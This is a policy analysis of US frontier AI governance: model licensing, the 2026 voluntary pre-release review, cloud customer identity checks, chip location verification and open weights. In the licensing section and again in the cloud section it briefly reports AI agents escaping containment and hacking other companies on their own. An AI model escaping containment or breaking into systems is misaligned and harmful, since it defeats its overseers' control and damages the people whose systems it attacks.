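The claim that licensing costs burden small developers more is plausible. Suppose an application costs $3 million in testing, legal work and auditors' fees. That adds about 2 percent to the cost of a training run at the American thresholds, which takes roughly $140 million in computing, but it quadruples the cost of a $1 million run. Waiting also hurts small companies more, because OpenAI can keep selling its last model while officials examine the next one, while a startup with a single product has nothing else to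 sell.

Supporters of licensing can reply that the government could bear some of the cost. The Food and Drug Administration charges more than $4 million to review a new drug that needs clinical data, but it waives the fee for a small company's first application. Government testers could likewise examine a small developer's model for free. But trials account for most of the expense of getting a drug approved, and the waiver does not cover them. An AI developer would similarly have to pay for most of its own evidence.

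Whether small developers would need a license depends on how lawmakers write the rule. Days after his 2023 testimony, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should not face licenses or audits. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that five to ten American companies are developing frontier systems. It suggests applying the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, which would leave out a university lab or a ten-person startup.

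This reply answers much of EFF's 2023 warning, but not as it applies to the senators' framework. The framework's category for high-risk situations had no minimum size, so a small facial-recognition company could have needed a license. That category targeted particular uses of AI, as EFF says regulation should. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that rules on uses can be just as burdensome as rules on models.

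An exemption for small companies also leaves a problem for medium-sized ones. A startup that wants to compete with OpenAI would be exempt only until its models became good enough to do so, and would then need a license that OpenAI already had. The objection that licensing favors incumbents is therefore more convincing for serious challengers than for hobbyists.

Some evidence suggests that large companies would shape the standards. Altman was among the first to propose the licensing agency. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the White House largely left out smaller and open-source developers when it previewed its new review procedure that August.

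Supporters could answer that officials need the companies' expertise and can guard against their influence. The senators' framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff, partly to stop people from moving back and forth between the regulator and the companies. An agency can also publish draft standards for public comment, as EFF's 2025 filing recommended for agencies that adopt AI tools. Incumbents also disagree among themselves, and IBM's witness opposed a new agency at the same hearing where Altman proposed one. None of this guarantees a fair standard, but Congress could require an open process, which would remove the main source of danger.

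The last premise, that concentration would do more harm than licensing would prevent, is the hardest to test because nobody has measured either harm. In a 2023 briefing, EFF rejected the idea that regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe. If licensing would prevent almost no harm, even a small loss of competition would outweigh its benefit.

That assumption looks weaker now. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, describes a summer in which AI agents escaped the environments meant to contain them and hacked into other companies. He points out that drug companies can't approve their own drugs and Boeing can't certify its own planes. Airliners also show that the public will accept a market with very few manufacturers when the alternative is more crashes. Frontier AI is already concentrated without any licensing law, mainly because training is so expensive, so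 licensing should be blamed only for the concentration it adds.

Even if a model is dangerous, requiring a license to release it may not help. In an article that Encode AI reposted, Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that many of the most concerning risks come from how companies use their models internally. She said that barriers to release would not reduce those risks and would lengthen the time that companies have advanced models independent experts cannot examine. Requiring a license for training could extend oversight to internal use, but it would also give officials power over research that might never lead to a product.

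Digital-rights organizations' argument against licensing is strongest when the license covers small developers, uses standards written in private, and applies only at release. If the license has a high threshold and public standards, opponents have to argue that it adds little safety, which was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now.

### The review under Executive Order 14409

In 2026, the Trump administration considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call (2026). *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026, Section 3), the order Trump signed on June 2, instead gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers.

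The procedure begins with a classified test of a model's cyber abilities, not with its training compute. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model," and a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners," which the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let organizations such as banks and hospitals use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get it.

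The 30 days end when the partners get access, and the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with them before public release. The order also says it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that felt mistreated could not sue under it.

Officials finished the framework around the start of August. On August 4 they discussed it with companies at the White House, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details. Forlini (2026), reporting the same meeting, described the document as the current draft, so it may have changed afterwards. An article on the AI Now Institute's website names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access. The institute is a research group critical of the industry.

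Five Democratic senators complained the same day (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In a letter, they gave the administration 30 days to explain the public process and standards it uses to decide when a model is dangerous enough to restrict (U.S. Senate, 2026). They allowed for a classified annex, so they were not asking it to publish the tests. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner wrote that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

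### Is it a license in practice?

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Adam Conner had already argued in an August piece for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, that what the government did next mattered more than that disclaimer.

His main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release it openly, but on June 26 it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8, news reports said the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The episode had many features of a licensing scheme, including access for officials, a restriction on who could use the model and a decision to lift that restriction.

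Licensing also needs a penalty for companies that release without permission, and the order has none. Conner argues that the export controls on Anthropic's models two weeks earlier served as the threat of one. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, and the company may have had other reasons to agree. *June EO a 'Continuation' of White House Approach to AI, Lawyer Says* (Thompson, 2026) quotes lawyers who thought early engagement could help a developer build credibility with the government. But Altman's comment shows that OpenAI wanted to launch sooner. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, though one case can't show what would happen to a company that refused.

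Some groups on the right worried from the start that the voluntary review in Trump's AI order could become more restrictive. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market institute, warned on the day he signed it that a voluntary review with classified benchmarks could turn into a gatekeeping system that favors incumbents (*White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, 2026). Thompson reports that the trade association NetChoice feared later administrations would not keep the arrangement voluntary.

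In Conner's worst case, secret rules could let the government choose the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner, with early access to a powerful model before an election, and leave out the Democratic National Committee without anyone else knowing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but he is right that the public would have trouble finding out. That is a good reason to publish at least the criteria for choosing partners.

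He wants Congress to keep the government's power to hold back a model but define it, perhaps by allowing temporary restrictions that the government must disclose and courts can review. That would be closer to a real licensing law than Trump's order is, but it would give developers legal protection they now lack.

### How the digital-rights groups responded

CDT welcomed the order with reservations. In a statement that Thompson quotes, Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, said the order tried to avoid mandatory licensing for new models, which he thought would have "deeply concerning implications." He called its testing and benchmarking programs important for cybersecurity and other risks. But he warned that the order should not become a way "to punish companies for political or other arbitrary reasons," and said CDT would watch how the government carried it out.

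CDT supported government testing and opposed a mandatory license in the same statement. The two positions are compatible because officials can examine a model without having the power to block it. They became harder to reconcile after a voluntary review of GPT-5.6 led to a delay that the developer did not want.

The September letter to Trump, which CDT helped lead, asked the administration to develop the framework in the open and publish it. ARI and the other signatories thanked the administration for trying to advance AI safely, and they did not ask Trump to end the review. Rocco, who announced the letter for ARI, said 28 organizations backed it. They could all support publication whatever they thought of licensing, so the letter is not evidence that they agree about licensing.

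In Guariglia's testimony, EFF did not comment on the order. In a post two weeks later, on June 18, EFF called the review a "voluntary, light-touch framework" and contrasted it with the export controls, which EFF opposed. EFF wrote this eight days before OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, so the phrase does not reflect how the review has worked since. In the same post, EFF accepted that real cybersecurity risks "may ultimately justify limited regulations," as long as the rules were rational and evenhanded. This is hard to reconcile with Guariglia's statement that limits on release are unnecessary, unless EFF had milder regulation in mind. EFF did not specify in the post which regulations it would accept.

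A limited search found no statement on the review from EPIC or Access Now up to December 2026. It also found no 2023 position on licensing AI models from EPIC, CDT or Public Knowledge, so EFF's briefing is the only statement from that year reported here.

### The case for mandatory review

The search found no digital-rights organization that favors mandatory approval, but other public-interest groups and writers have argued for stronger review. In a May 11 letter to Trump, ARI (2026) commended his reported plan to screen models before release. It said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had shown how broad the national-security risks were, and that the country needed to move beyond voluntary oversight led by developers. Across its letters, ARI consistently argues for government review with public rules.

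An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says the order's main flaw is that it has no mandatory requirement. It argues that cyber ability is a good place to start because officials can test for it, and the results are much less open to dispute than a judgment about whether a model could help build a bioweapon. A tester can give a model software with a known vulnerability and see whether it breaks in. Clear results also leave officials less room for favoritism, which partly answers the complaint about arbitrary power.

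*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar point about the benchmark. The center wrote that the order rejects an "FDA for AI" but builds the measuring tool that a workable mandatory system would need. The usual objection to an FDA for AI is that nobody knows what the equivalent of a clinical trial would be. A reliable cyber benchmark would provide that equivalent, but only for cyber risks.

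The most obvious argument for a mandatory rule is that a careless company can ignore a voluntary one, and may gain by launching while its competitors spend a month under review. The accord that Trump and six companies signed on September 29 did not change this. The companies promise to set up internal controls and hire outside auditors, but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. Sanger quotes Ben Buchanan, who helped write similar pledges in 2023, as saying that the federal government will need to act again. Buchanan has also consulted for Anthropic and other AI companies.

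*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a fair review could work. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, because governments have long done this with technologies with both civilian and military uses, but she is concerned about discretion in the process. She reports that roughly 100 organizations had early access to models under the informal process that summer, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

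Her answer to the secrecy problem comes from export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published the key length, in bits, at which the rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, or a compute figure as a first screen, and keeping the tests secret. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether the model would need a review.

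De Mooy would also require officials to respond to the results by choosing from a fixed list of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a short delay for more evidence, and to give written reasons. A developer could appeal to another government authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed and how long the reviews took. These rules cover most of what Altman and the senators left unspecified in 2023.

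Her rule for missed deadlines would do the most to protect developers. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless they invoked a specific legal power and explained why. Under an ordinary license, a developer that heard nothing would have to keep waiting.

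## Identity checks on cloud computing customers

Identity checks happen when a customer rents the computers, much earlier than the June 2026 review, which starts with a finished or nearly finished model. The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, proposed on January 29, 2024, would have required American cloud providers to check the identity of every foreign customer and tell the government about those training certain large AI models.

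Trump ordered the identity checks on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, after hackers linked to Russia broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds breach. Allison and Triolo (2024) write in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that the effort stalled early in the Biden administration amid pushback from industry. Biden's AI order of October 2023 revived it and added the duty to report on AI training. The proposal was so broad because it was partly meant to catch hackers. A hacker may need only one cheap server, so such a rule has to cover far more people than a rule about large AI models.

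### A foreign researcher opens an account

Before a researcher in Nairobi could open an account to rent eight AI chips from an American provider, the provider would have to collect her full legal name, street address, email address, telephone number, the places from which she would use the service, and her means of payment, including her credit card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also record the internet protocol (IP) address, date and time of each log-in. An IP address often gives a rough location, so these records would partly show where and when she worked. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

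If a customer rented through a company, the provider would need similar details about the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25 percent of it. An investor who never used the account could have to provide a home address.

The provider would then have to verify her identity well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who she was. It could use documents, other methods or both, and would write its own procedures to suit its size and customers. Those procedures would have to include rules for when to refuse an account to someone it could not verify, and when to allow access with restrictions or extra monitoring.

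The proposed identity checks did not depend on how much computing a customer wanted. The proposal covered free trials, and its definition of infrastructure included proxy services and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites on servers close to their readers. A foreign newspaper that used an American content delivery network to keep its site online would have gone through the same kind of checks as an AI laboratory.

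The provider would keep all the information it collected about a customer, along with a copy or description of any document it relied on, for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it. The department chose two years so that law enforcement could still get the records if it later suspected the account. Providers would have to limit access to employees who needed it and protect the records with encryption or similar measures.

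Under the rules described so far, the provider keeps the data unless the government asks for it. Section 7.308 of the proposal would have changed that for AI training. If the researcher joined a well-funded laboratory that rented thousands of chips to train a large model, the provider would have had to report the laboratory to the Commerce Department within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. "Knowledge" included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, so a provider could not have avoided the duty by deliberately not asking.

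The report would contain the identifying details, including the log-in records, and information about the training run: the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, how the laboratory protected the model's weights, and any breach of that protection in the past four years. The department could ask follow-up questions, which the provider would have to answer within another 15 days. The laboratory might never learn about the report. The proposal's definition of a customer identification program mentions telling customers about disclosures, but its detailed requirements set no deadline or method for doing so.

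The department could also order providers to restrict or close accounts, for particular foreigners or for a whole country where a significant number of people used American services for malicious purposes. It would have to publish its reasons, and an order would lapse after a year unless the department renewed it. This process would be more open than the 2026 review framework. But the researcher in Nairobi could still lose her account because of what other people in Kenya had done.

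### An American customer proves it

The proposed identity checks did not apply to US persons, a category that included citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under American law and anyone located in the United States. A graduate student from India who rents chips in Chicago would count while she was in the country. But providers had to use "reasonable due diligence" to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person.

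In comments filed on April 29, 2024, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) worried about how customers would prove they were US persons. CDT took "US person" to mean, generally, a citizen or green-card holder, and pointed out that few documents prove either: a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate. A driver's license does not, since foreign visitors can get one. The proposal allowed other methods but didn't specify them, so CDT expected providers to demand these documents and keep copies to show auditors. This would expose customers including journalists, dissidents and people who often travel abroad on business.

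Under the proposal's definition, part of this problem is smaller than CDT suggested, because a customer who only needs to show that she is in the United States might manage with a local address and an American IP address. But the student in Chicago would become a foreign customer if she went home for the summer and logged in from Delhi. An American citizen living in Berlin could not rely on location and would have to show a passport. A Delaware startup would itself pass the check, but if a co-founder in Toronto owned 30 percent of it, the provider would have to verify him as a foreign owner.

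CDT asked the department to specify which evidence was acceptable and to require providers to destroy identity documents promptly after checking them. The department had already asked the public whether to require secure deletion for accounts belonging only to US persons, so the deletion request should have been easy to grant. The department also needed to settle how much data it wanted from Americans, because its explanation of the rule described collecting a minimum set from all prospective customers, while the rule's text required that set only from foreign ones.

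The penalties gave providers a reason to keep too much customer data, such as passport scans, in case they were audited. A violation could bring a civil penalty of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and a willful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

### The Stored Communications Act

CDT supported the department's aim of stopping foreign attackers from exploiting American infrastructure, but objected mainly that section 7.308 would force providers to break a federal law.

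The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars service providers from sharing the emails and other messages they hold, with exceptions such as when the government compels them to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). The Act also protects customer records, which the government normally needs legal process to get. A subpoena, which officials can often issue without a judge, is enough for basic details such as a name, address and means of payment. More sensitive information requires a court order or a warrant.

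The Act applies to any "remote computing service," meaning one that provides "computer storage or processing services" to the public. The proposal defined infrastructure as a service as one that provides "processing, storage, networks" or other basic computing resources. A company that rents servers to the public fits both definitions. The Act bars such a company from giving customer records to the government without legal process unless an exception applies, but section 7.308 would require it to send those records within 15 days, without a subpoena or a judge's approval. An agency's rule cannot override a statute, so the Act would prevail over the reporting duty.

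Salgado and Litt had made this argument six days earlier in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (2024), which CDT cited. Neither is an obvious opponent of government access to data. Richard Salgado, a former federal prosecutor, was Google's director of law enforcement and information security for 13 years, and Robert Litt was the top lawyer in the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

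The department's proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law from the 1970s that lets the president control foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Salgado and Litt argued that this general law does not override the Stored Communications Act, which is later and more specific. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added an exception to the Stored Communications Act for imminent danger to life. It could have added another for declared emergencies, but did not. The danger-to-life exception would not apply either, since a foreign company training a model does not pose an imminent danger to anyone's life.

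Customer consent is a more promising way for the government to resolve the legal conflict. The Act lets a provider disclose records if the customer agrees, and the department could have told providers to include that agreement in every contract for a large training run. CDT said the exception did not apply, and that was true of the proposal as written, because section 7.308 did not require consent. A court might refuse to recognize consent that the government had made a condition of renting a computer. But the idea is plausible enough that the conflict may have been easier to fix than CDT implied.

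The Act also covers only services offered to the public. Amazon's cloud clearly qualifies, but a data center leased entirely to one AI laboratory may not. CDT allowed for this in its request, asking the department to drop section 7.308 or limit it to companies outside the Act. If the department did neither, CDT wanted it to explain in detail how the reports could be legal. Salgado and Litt accepted that the department might have an explanation but found no mention of the problem in the proposal.

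CDT proposed that the government instead use the powers it already had. Officials could subpoena a provider in a criminal investigation, or send a national security letter, a demand that needs no judge, in an investigation of terrorism or spying. They might need a court order for the log-in records. These powers help officials investigate someone they already suspect, but not find customers they have never heard of, which was the purpose of the reports. If the government should have that kind of overview, Congress, not the Commerce Department, would have to amend the Act to allow it, and could limit how officials use the data.

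House members Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar have since tried something like this on a smaller scale, introducing the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would amend existing law to let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give companies "the legal clarity they need." Permitting these reports would have little point if every provider already felt free to make them, so the bill fits CDT's view that existing law is an obstacle, although companies may have been worried about a different law. Reports of suspected misuse would also reveal much less than reports of every large foreign training run, but each provider would decide for itself what looked suspicious.

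### Which models "could be used" for hacking?

The reporting duty applied to large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity." The examples included finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up access, and generating disinformation.

CDT argued that the definition covered almost any large model. Programmers already used language models to write code, and the same models could write tools for finding and exploiting bugs. Microsoft and OpenAI had seen attackers using AI as an ordinary productivity aid. Including disinformation broadened the definition further, because a model that can't write code can still produce a fake photograph or a misleading article. CDT could not tell what large model would fall outside the definition, so the government might keep a record of any foreigner who rented enough computing power to train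 one.

The definition also required a model either to meet the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model," which has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well at tasks that pose serious risks, or to "otherwise" have technical parameters of concern. The department planned to publish the exact conditions later and said they might include an amount of training compute. Publishing a threshold of 10^26 operations would have answered most of CDT's complaint, since very few foreign customers would have come near it.

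But the department had not published a figure when it asked for comments, so CDT had to judge the rule without knowing whom it would cover. The word "otherwise" also allowed the department to set a much lower threshold. The department planned to set and update the conditions through interpretive rules, which agencies can usually issue without asking for public comment, so the laboratory in Nairobi could be exempt one year and covered the next.

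CDT's evidence from early 2024 now looks dated. Microsoft had described attackers' gains from AI as "incremental," but by the summer of 2026 AI agents were breaking into companies' systems on their own. This gives the government a stronger reason to want information, but it doesn't fix the problem with the wording. As more models become useful for hacking, a test based on whether a model could help with hacking distinguishes less between them.

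### Two years of records

CDT objected that the record-keeping duties were disproportionate, because they applied to every foreign customer in order to help prosecute the few who broke the law. It did not claim that the duties were illegal. The Stored Communications Act limits what providers give to the government, and here providers would only be keeping the data themselves.

The rule could also create the danger it was meant to reduce, because a provider holding the names, card details and log-in histories of all its foreign customers would be an attractive target for hackers. CDT added that the two-year requirement conflicted with the European Union's data protection law, which in many circumstances requires companies to delete personal data they are not using. It asked the department to require providers to keep less data, for a shorter period. It warned that foreign customers might otherwise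 move to providers outside the United States, which would cost American companies business and might leave those customers on less secure services.

This last argument depends on whether customers would leave. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented infrastructure, by Allison and Triolo's figures. A researcher who needs thousands of advanced chips has few alternatives, but someone who needs a small server for a newspaper or a human-rights group has many. The customers who could most easily avoid the checks would therefore include many people the government had no reason to check.

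The Department of Commerce received 21 comments when it first asked for views on customer checks in 2021, and its summary of them shows different priorities from CDT's. Most commenters expected substantial compliance costs. Some doubted that the checks would work, because skilled attackers would find ways around them, and many supported keeping records on a broad range of services. CDT barely mentioned cost and focused almost entirely on surveillance. The department estimated that each provider would spend an average of 274 hours setting up its program, about seven weeks' work for one employee, and 91 hours a year maintaining it. That would burden a small hosting company much more than Amazon, but CDT did not argue that the checks would favor incumbents.

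It is unclear whether EFF, Access Now, EPIC or the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) commented on either version, so CDT's filing may not represent digital-rights groups in general.

### What customer checks can achieve

The best argument for the checks is that attackers now rent a server, carry out an attack from it and move to another before investigators have the first provider's records. Foreign resellers, who rent capacity from an American company and rent it out again, may not know who their customers are, so there may be no customer records to subpoena. Banks have had to identify their customers for years for much the same reason.

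Allison and Triolo give two more reasons, both related to AI training. Export controls kept Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting them, and the government would have learned from reports which ones were doing so. Officials also wanted to know who was building the most capable models in any country.

Even if criminals lie about their identity, identity checks are more likely to work on the few customers who train very large models than on the many who might be hackers. Someone renting a $20 server can use a stolen card and a forged document, and may be gone before anyone notices. A company spending tens of millions of dollars over several months has to negotiate a contract and pay invoices. It can hide behind a shell company, but its provider has time and commercial reasons to find out who is paying.

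That suggests a narrower rule that requires checks only above a large volume of computing. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier, the researcher in Nairobi who rents eight chips for a month spends about $11,500 and uses roughly 8 × 10^21 operations. A threshold of 10^24 operations would exempt her, since she uses less than a hundredth of that, but would cover any customer who spent about $1.4 million. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, similarly tied its customer checks to the amount of computing needed to train a covered model.

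A developer could try to avoid the trigger by splitting its work among several accounts. A run of 10^26 operations would need more than a hundred accounts to stay below 10^24 in each, and the chips in all of them would have to keep exchanging data, which is slow between separate clusters. Splitting a run among fewer accounts is easier, so lawmakers would want to set the trigger well below the compute used to train the models that worry them. The trigger would still do nothing about ordinary hacking.

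The department could have kept the checks on small accounts while better protecting customers' privacy. The draft already let providers keep a description of a document instead of a copy. The department could have required this, so that a provider would record that it had seen a valid passport on a certain date and then delete the scan. It could also have dropped the requirement for log-in histories on customers nobody suspected, though investigators would have lost some of the evidence they most wanted.

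Under the proposal, providers could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program to detect and stop abuse, using warning signs such as suspicious account activity. This approach targets behavior, as CDT Europe later recommended for model safeguards. But the department would also consider whether the provider voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information, within the limits of existing law. A privacy group might dislike that more than the passport check, because it rewards companies for cooperating without being ordered to. CDT's comments do not discuss the exemption, which did not cover the section 7.308 reports.

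Allison and Triolo suggested taking the American government out of most of the reporting. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected information under agreed rules, and cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its report. This could avoid much of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what providers disclose but lets customers report on themselves. It might also satisfy governments that resent American control of the cloud. French experts had already warned President Emmanuel Macron that the American plan could "reinforce American dominance." But the proposal needs agreements with many countries, and China, which Washington most wants to watch, would be the hardest to include.

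### What became of the proposal

The Department of Commerce's 2024 *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* seems to have stalled. It was still a proposal in March 2025, and a limited search found neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal by late 2026. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the stated basis for the training reports, the part CDT objected to most. The identity checks had a separate basis in Trump's own 2021 order, so a future rule could bring them back without section 7.308.

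Since then, the government has concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Commerce Department dropped Biden's worldwide limits on chip exports in 2025. According to Kharon, it warned at the time that cloud services used to train models for companies based in China might need a license if the provider knew of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Export rules were harder to apply to ordinary commercial training. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export.

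The Remote Access Security Act would change that by letting the government extend export controls to remote use of an item that could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House passed the bill on January 12, 2026 (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it as of that November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. In support of the Senate version, Senator McCormick's office (2025) said that the Commerce Department had no authority to require a license when bad actors used advanced American chips remotely. Ron Wyden, one of the Senate's best-known critics of government surveillance, is a sponsor of that version.

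The bill is about licenses, but a provider can't tell whether a customer needs one without knowing who the customer is. JPMorgan analysts cited by NDTV Profit thought the bill could lead American authorities to make Asian cloud companies verify their customers. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS called the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. A broader one would presumably bring more customers under scrutiny.

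Without waiting for the Senate, Nvidia said it would stop selling AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their processors to Chinese companies. To show that it is under the limit, a cloud company has to know where its customers come from. A supplier can impose that check by contract, without the kind of public comment period that let CDT object in 2024.

The department's rule of November 16, 2026 moved partly in the same direction. It took effect immediately, and according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), it requires overseas data centers that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. If a data center has to identify only its customers from the listed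 countries, the rule is far narrower than the 2024 proposal, which covered all foreign customers. If it has to identify every customer, the researcher in Nairobi could be covered because a Chinese company rents machines in the same building. It is unclear whether CDT or other digital-rights groups have taken a position on the rule.

### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, another proposal in Congress, would have companies verify that advanced chips stay where they are supposed to be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes one method, in which a "landmark" server at a known place contacts the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometers away. For a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometers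 apart, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds.

Critics compare mandatory chip tracking to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s device that gave the U.S. government a built-in way to decrypt communications. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that an AT&T researcher found a serious flaw in Clipper in 1994, and argues that a mandatory tracking mechanism would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* adds that owners could disable location signals or route them through other networks, and that the location records could expose sensitive sites.

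The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers that a location check cannot decrypt anything. Companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The government would not get a live feed, and the check could simply confirm that a chip was within 50 miles of where it should be.

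The supporters have the better argument on privacy. Clipper exposed people's conversations, whereas this check gives the approximate location of a machine that usually sits in a data center with thousands of others. Rerouting is also less effective against a timing test than it sounds, because a detour slows the reply and makes the chip seem farther away. The security complaint is harder to dismiss, since attackers can probe any function that answers outside messages. A limited search found no statement on the bill from EFF or any other digital-rights organization.

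Location checks can't replace identity checks. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under American investigation over possible export violations, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia. A chip that has never left Malaysia would pass every location test even while a customer in Shenzhen used it to train a model, and only the data center's records would show who the customer was.

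## Open weights, export controls and the free-speech argument

The Commerce Department's identity checks would have applied during training. Once a model is trained, a government's options for controlling who uses it depend heavily on whether the developer publishes the weights. In June 2026 the department could cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models almost at once, because Anthropic had never published their weights. EFF objected with a free-speech argument that it had first made for encryption software in the 1990s. CDT had used much the same argument in 2024 to defend open weights, where it fits better.

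### Why nobody can take back published weights

A closed model runs on the company's servers, so the company can change what the model does for everyone at once or block individual users. In comments to NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, CDT (2024) gave two examples from that January. Microsoft tightened its filters after people used its image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, and ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, blocked the user who had faked President Biden's voice for robocalls.

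A company that publishes weights gives up that control. Users run their own copies, which the publisher can't monitor or delete. The publisher can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Most people install security updates because the old bug puts them at risk, but a safety update to an AI model removes an ability, so anyone who wants to misuse that ability has a reason to keep the old version, as CDT acknowledged. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn," according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*.

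A law that requires developers to shut down dangerous models therefore has the same problem as revoking a license. If the law covers only copies the developer controls, it does little about open models. If it covers every copy, no open developer can comply, so the law effectively bans open weights.

If officials must approve models before release, they can later reverse a mistaken approval of a closed model but not of an open one. Cautious officials therefore have a reason to take longer over open models or refuse them.

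Closed developers' control over their models reduces users' privacy, because a company can't detect misuse without looking at what its users do. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to accept 30 days of data retention so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. People who run an open model on their own laptops don't have to send their data to anyone, which CDT counted among the benefits of open weights.

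### What CDT told the government about open models

Biden's October 2023 order asked for advice on models whose weights are widely available. CDT filed its comments on March 27, 2024, two days after joining Mozilla, other civil-society groups and academics in a letter urging the Commerce Secretary to protect openness in AI.

CDT claimed that open weights increase competition. Researchers had fine-tuned Meta's open Llama model into a chatbot called Vicuna for about $300, and it did well against ChatGPT in early tests. Another team built a similar chatbot for about $100. These figures exclude the much larger cost of training Llama. Open weights help small developers because Meta had already paid that cost. But CDT noted that openness can also strengthen big companies, as it did when Google gave away mobile operating systems and browsers.

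Open weights also let outsiders examine a model more thoroughly. CDT described a study of how language models judge people who use African American English. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence when a defendant's statement was in that dialect, but the researchers couldn't run all their tests on it because OpenAI's interface showed the probabilities of only the five most likely next words or word fragments. A company could give researchers fuller access without publishing the weights, but it could withdraw that access later. More than 300 researchers had signed a letter complaining that AI companies suspended accounts and changed their terms to deter some kinds of testing.

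CDT weighed these benefits against what it called marginal risk, meaning the danger open models add beyond what closed models, smaller models and the internet already make possible. It cited an exercise by the research organization RAND in which teams pretended to plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test with GPT-4 and found only "mild uplifts," which were also not statistically significant.

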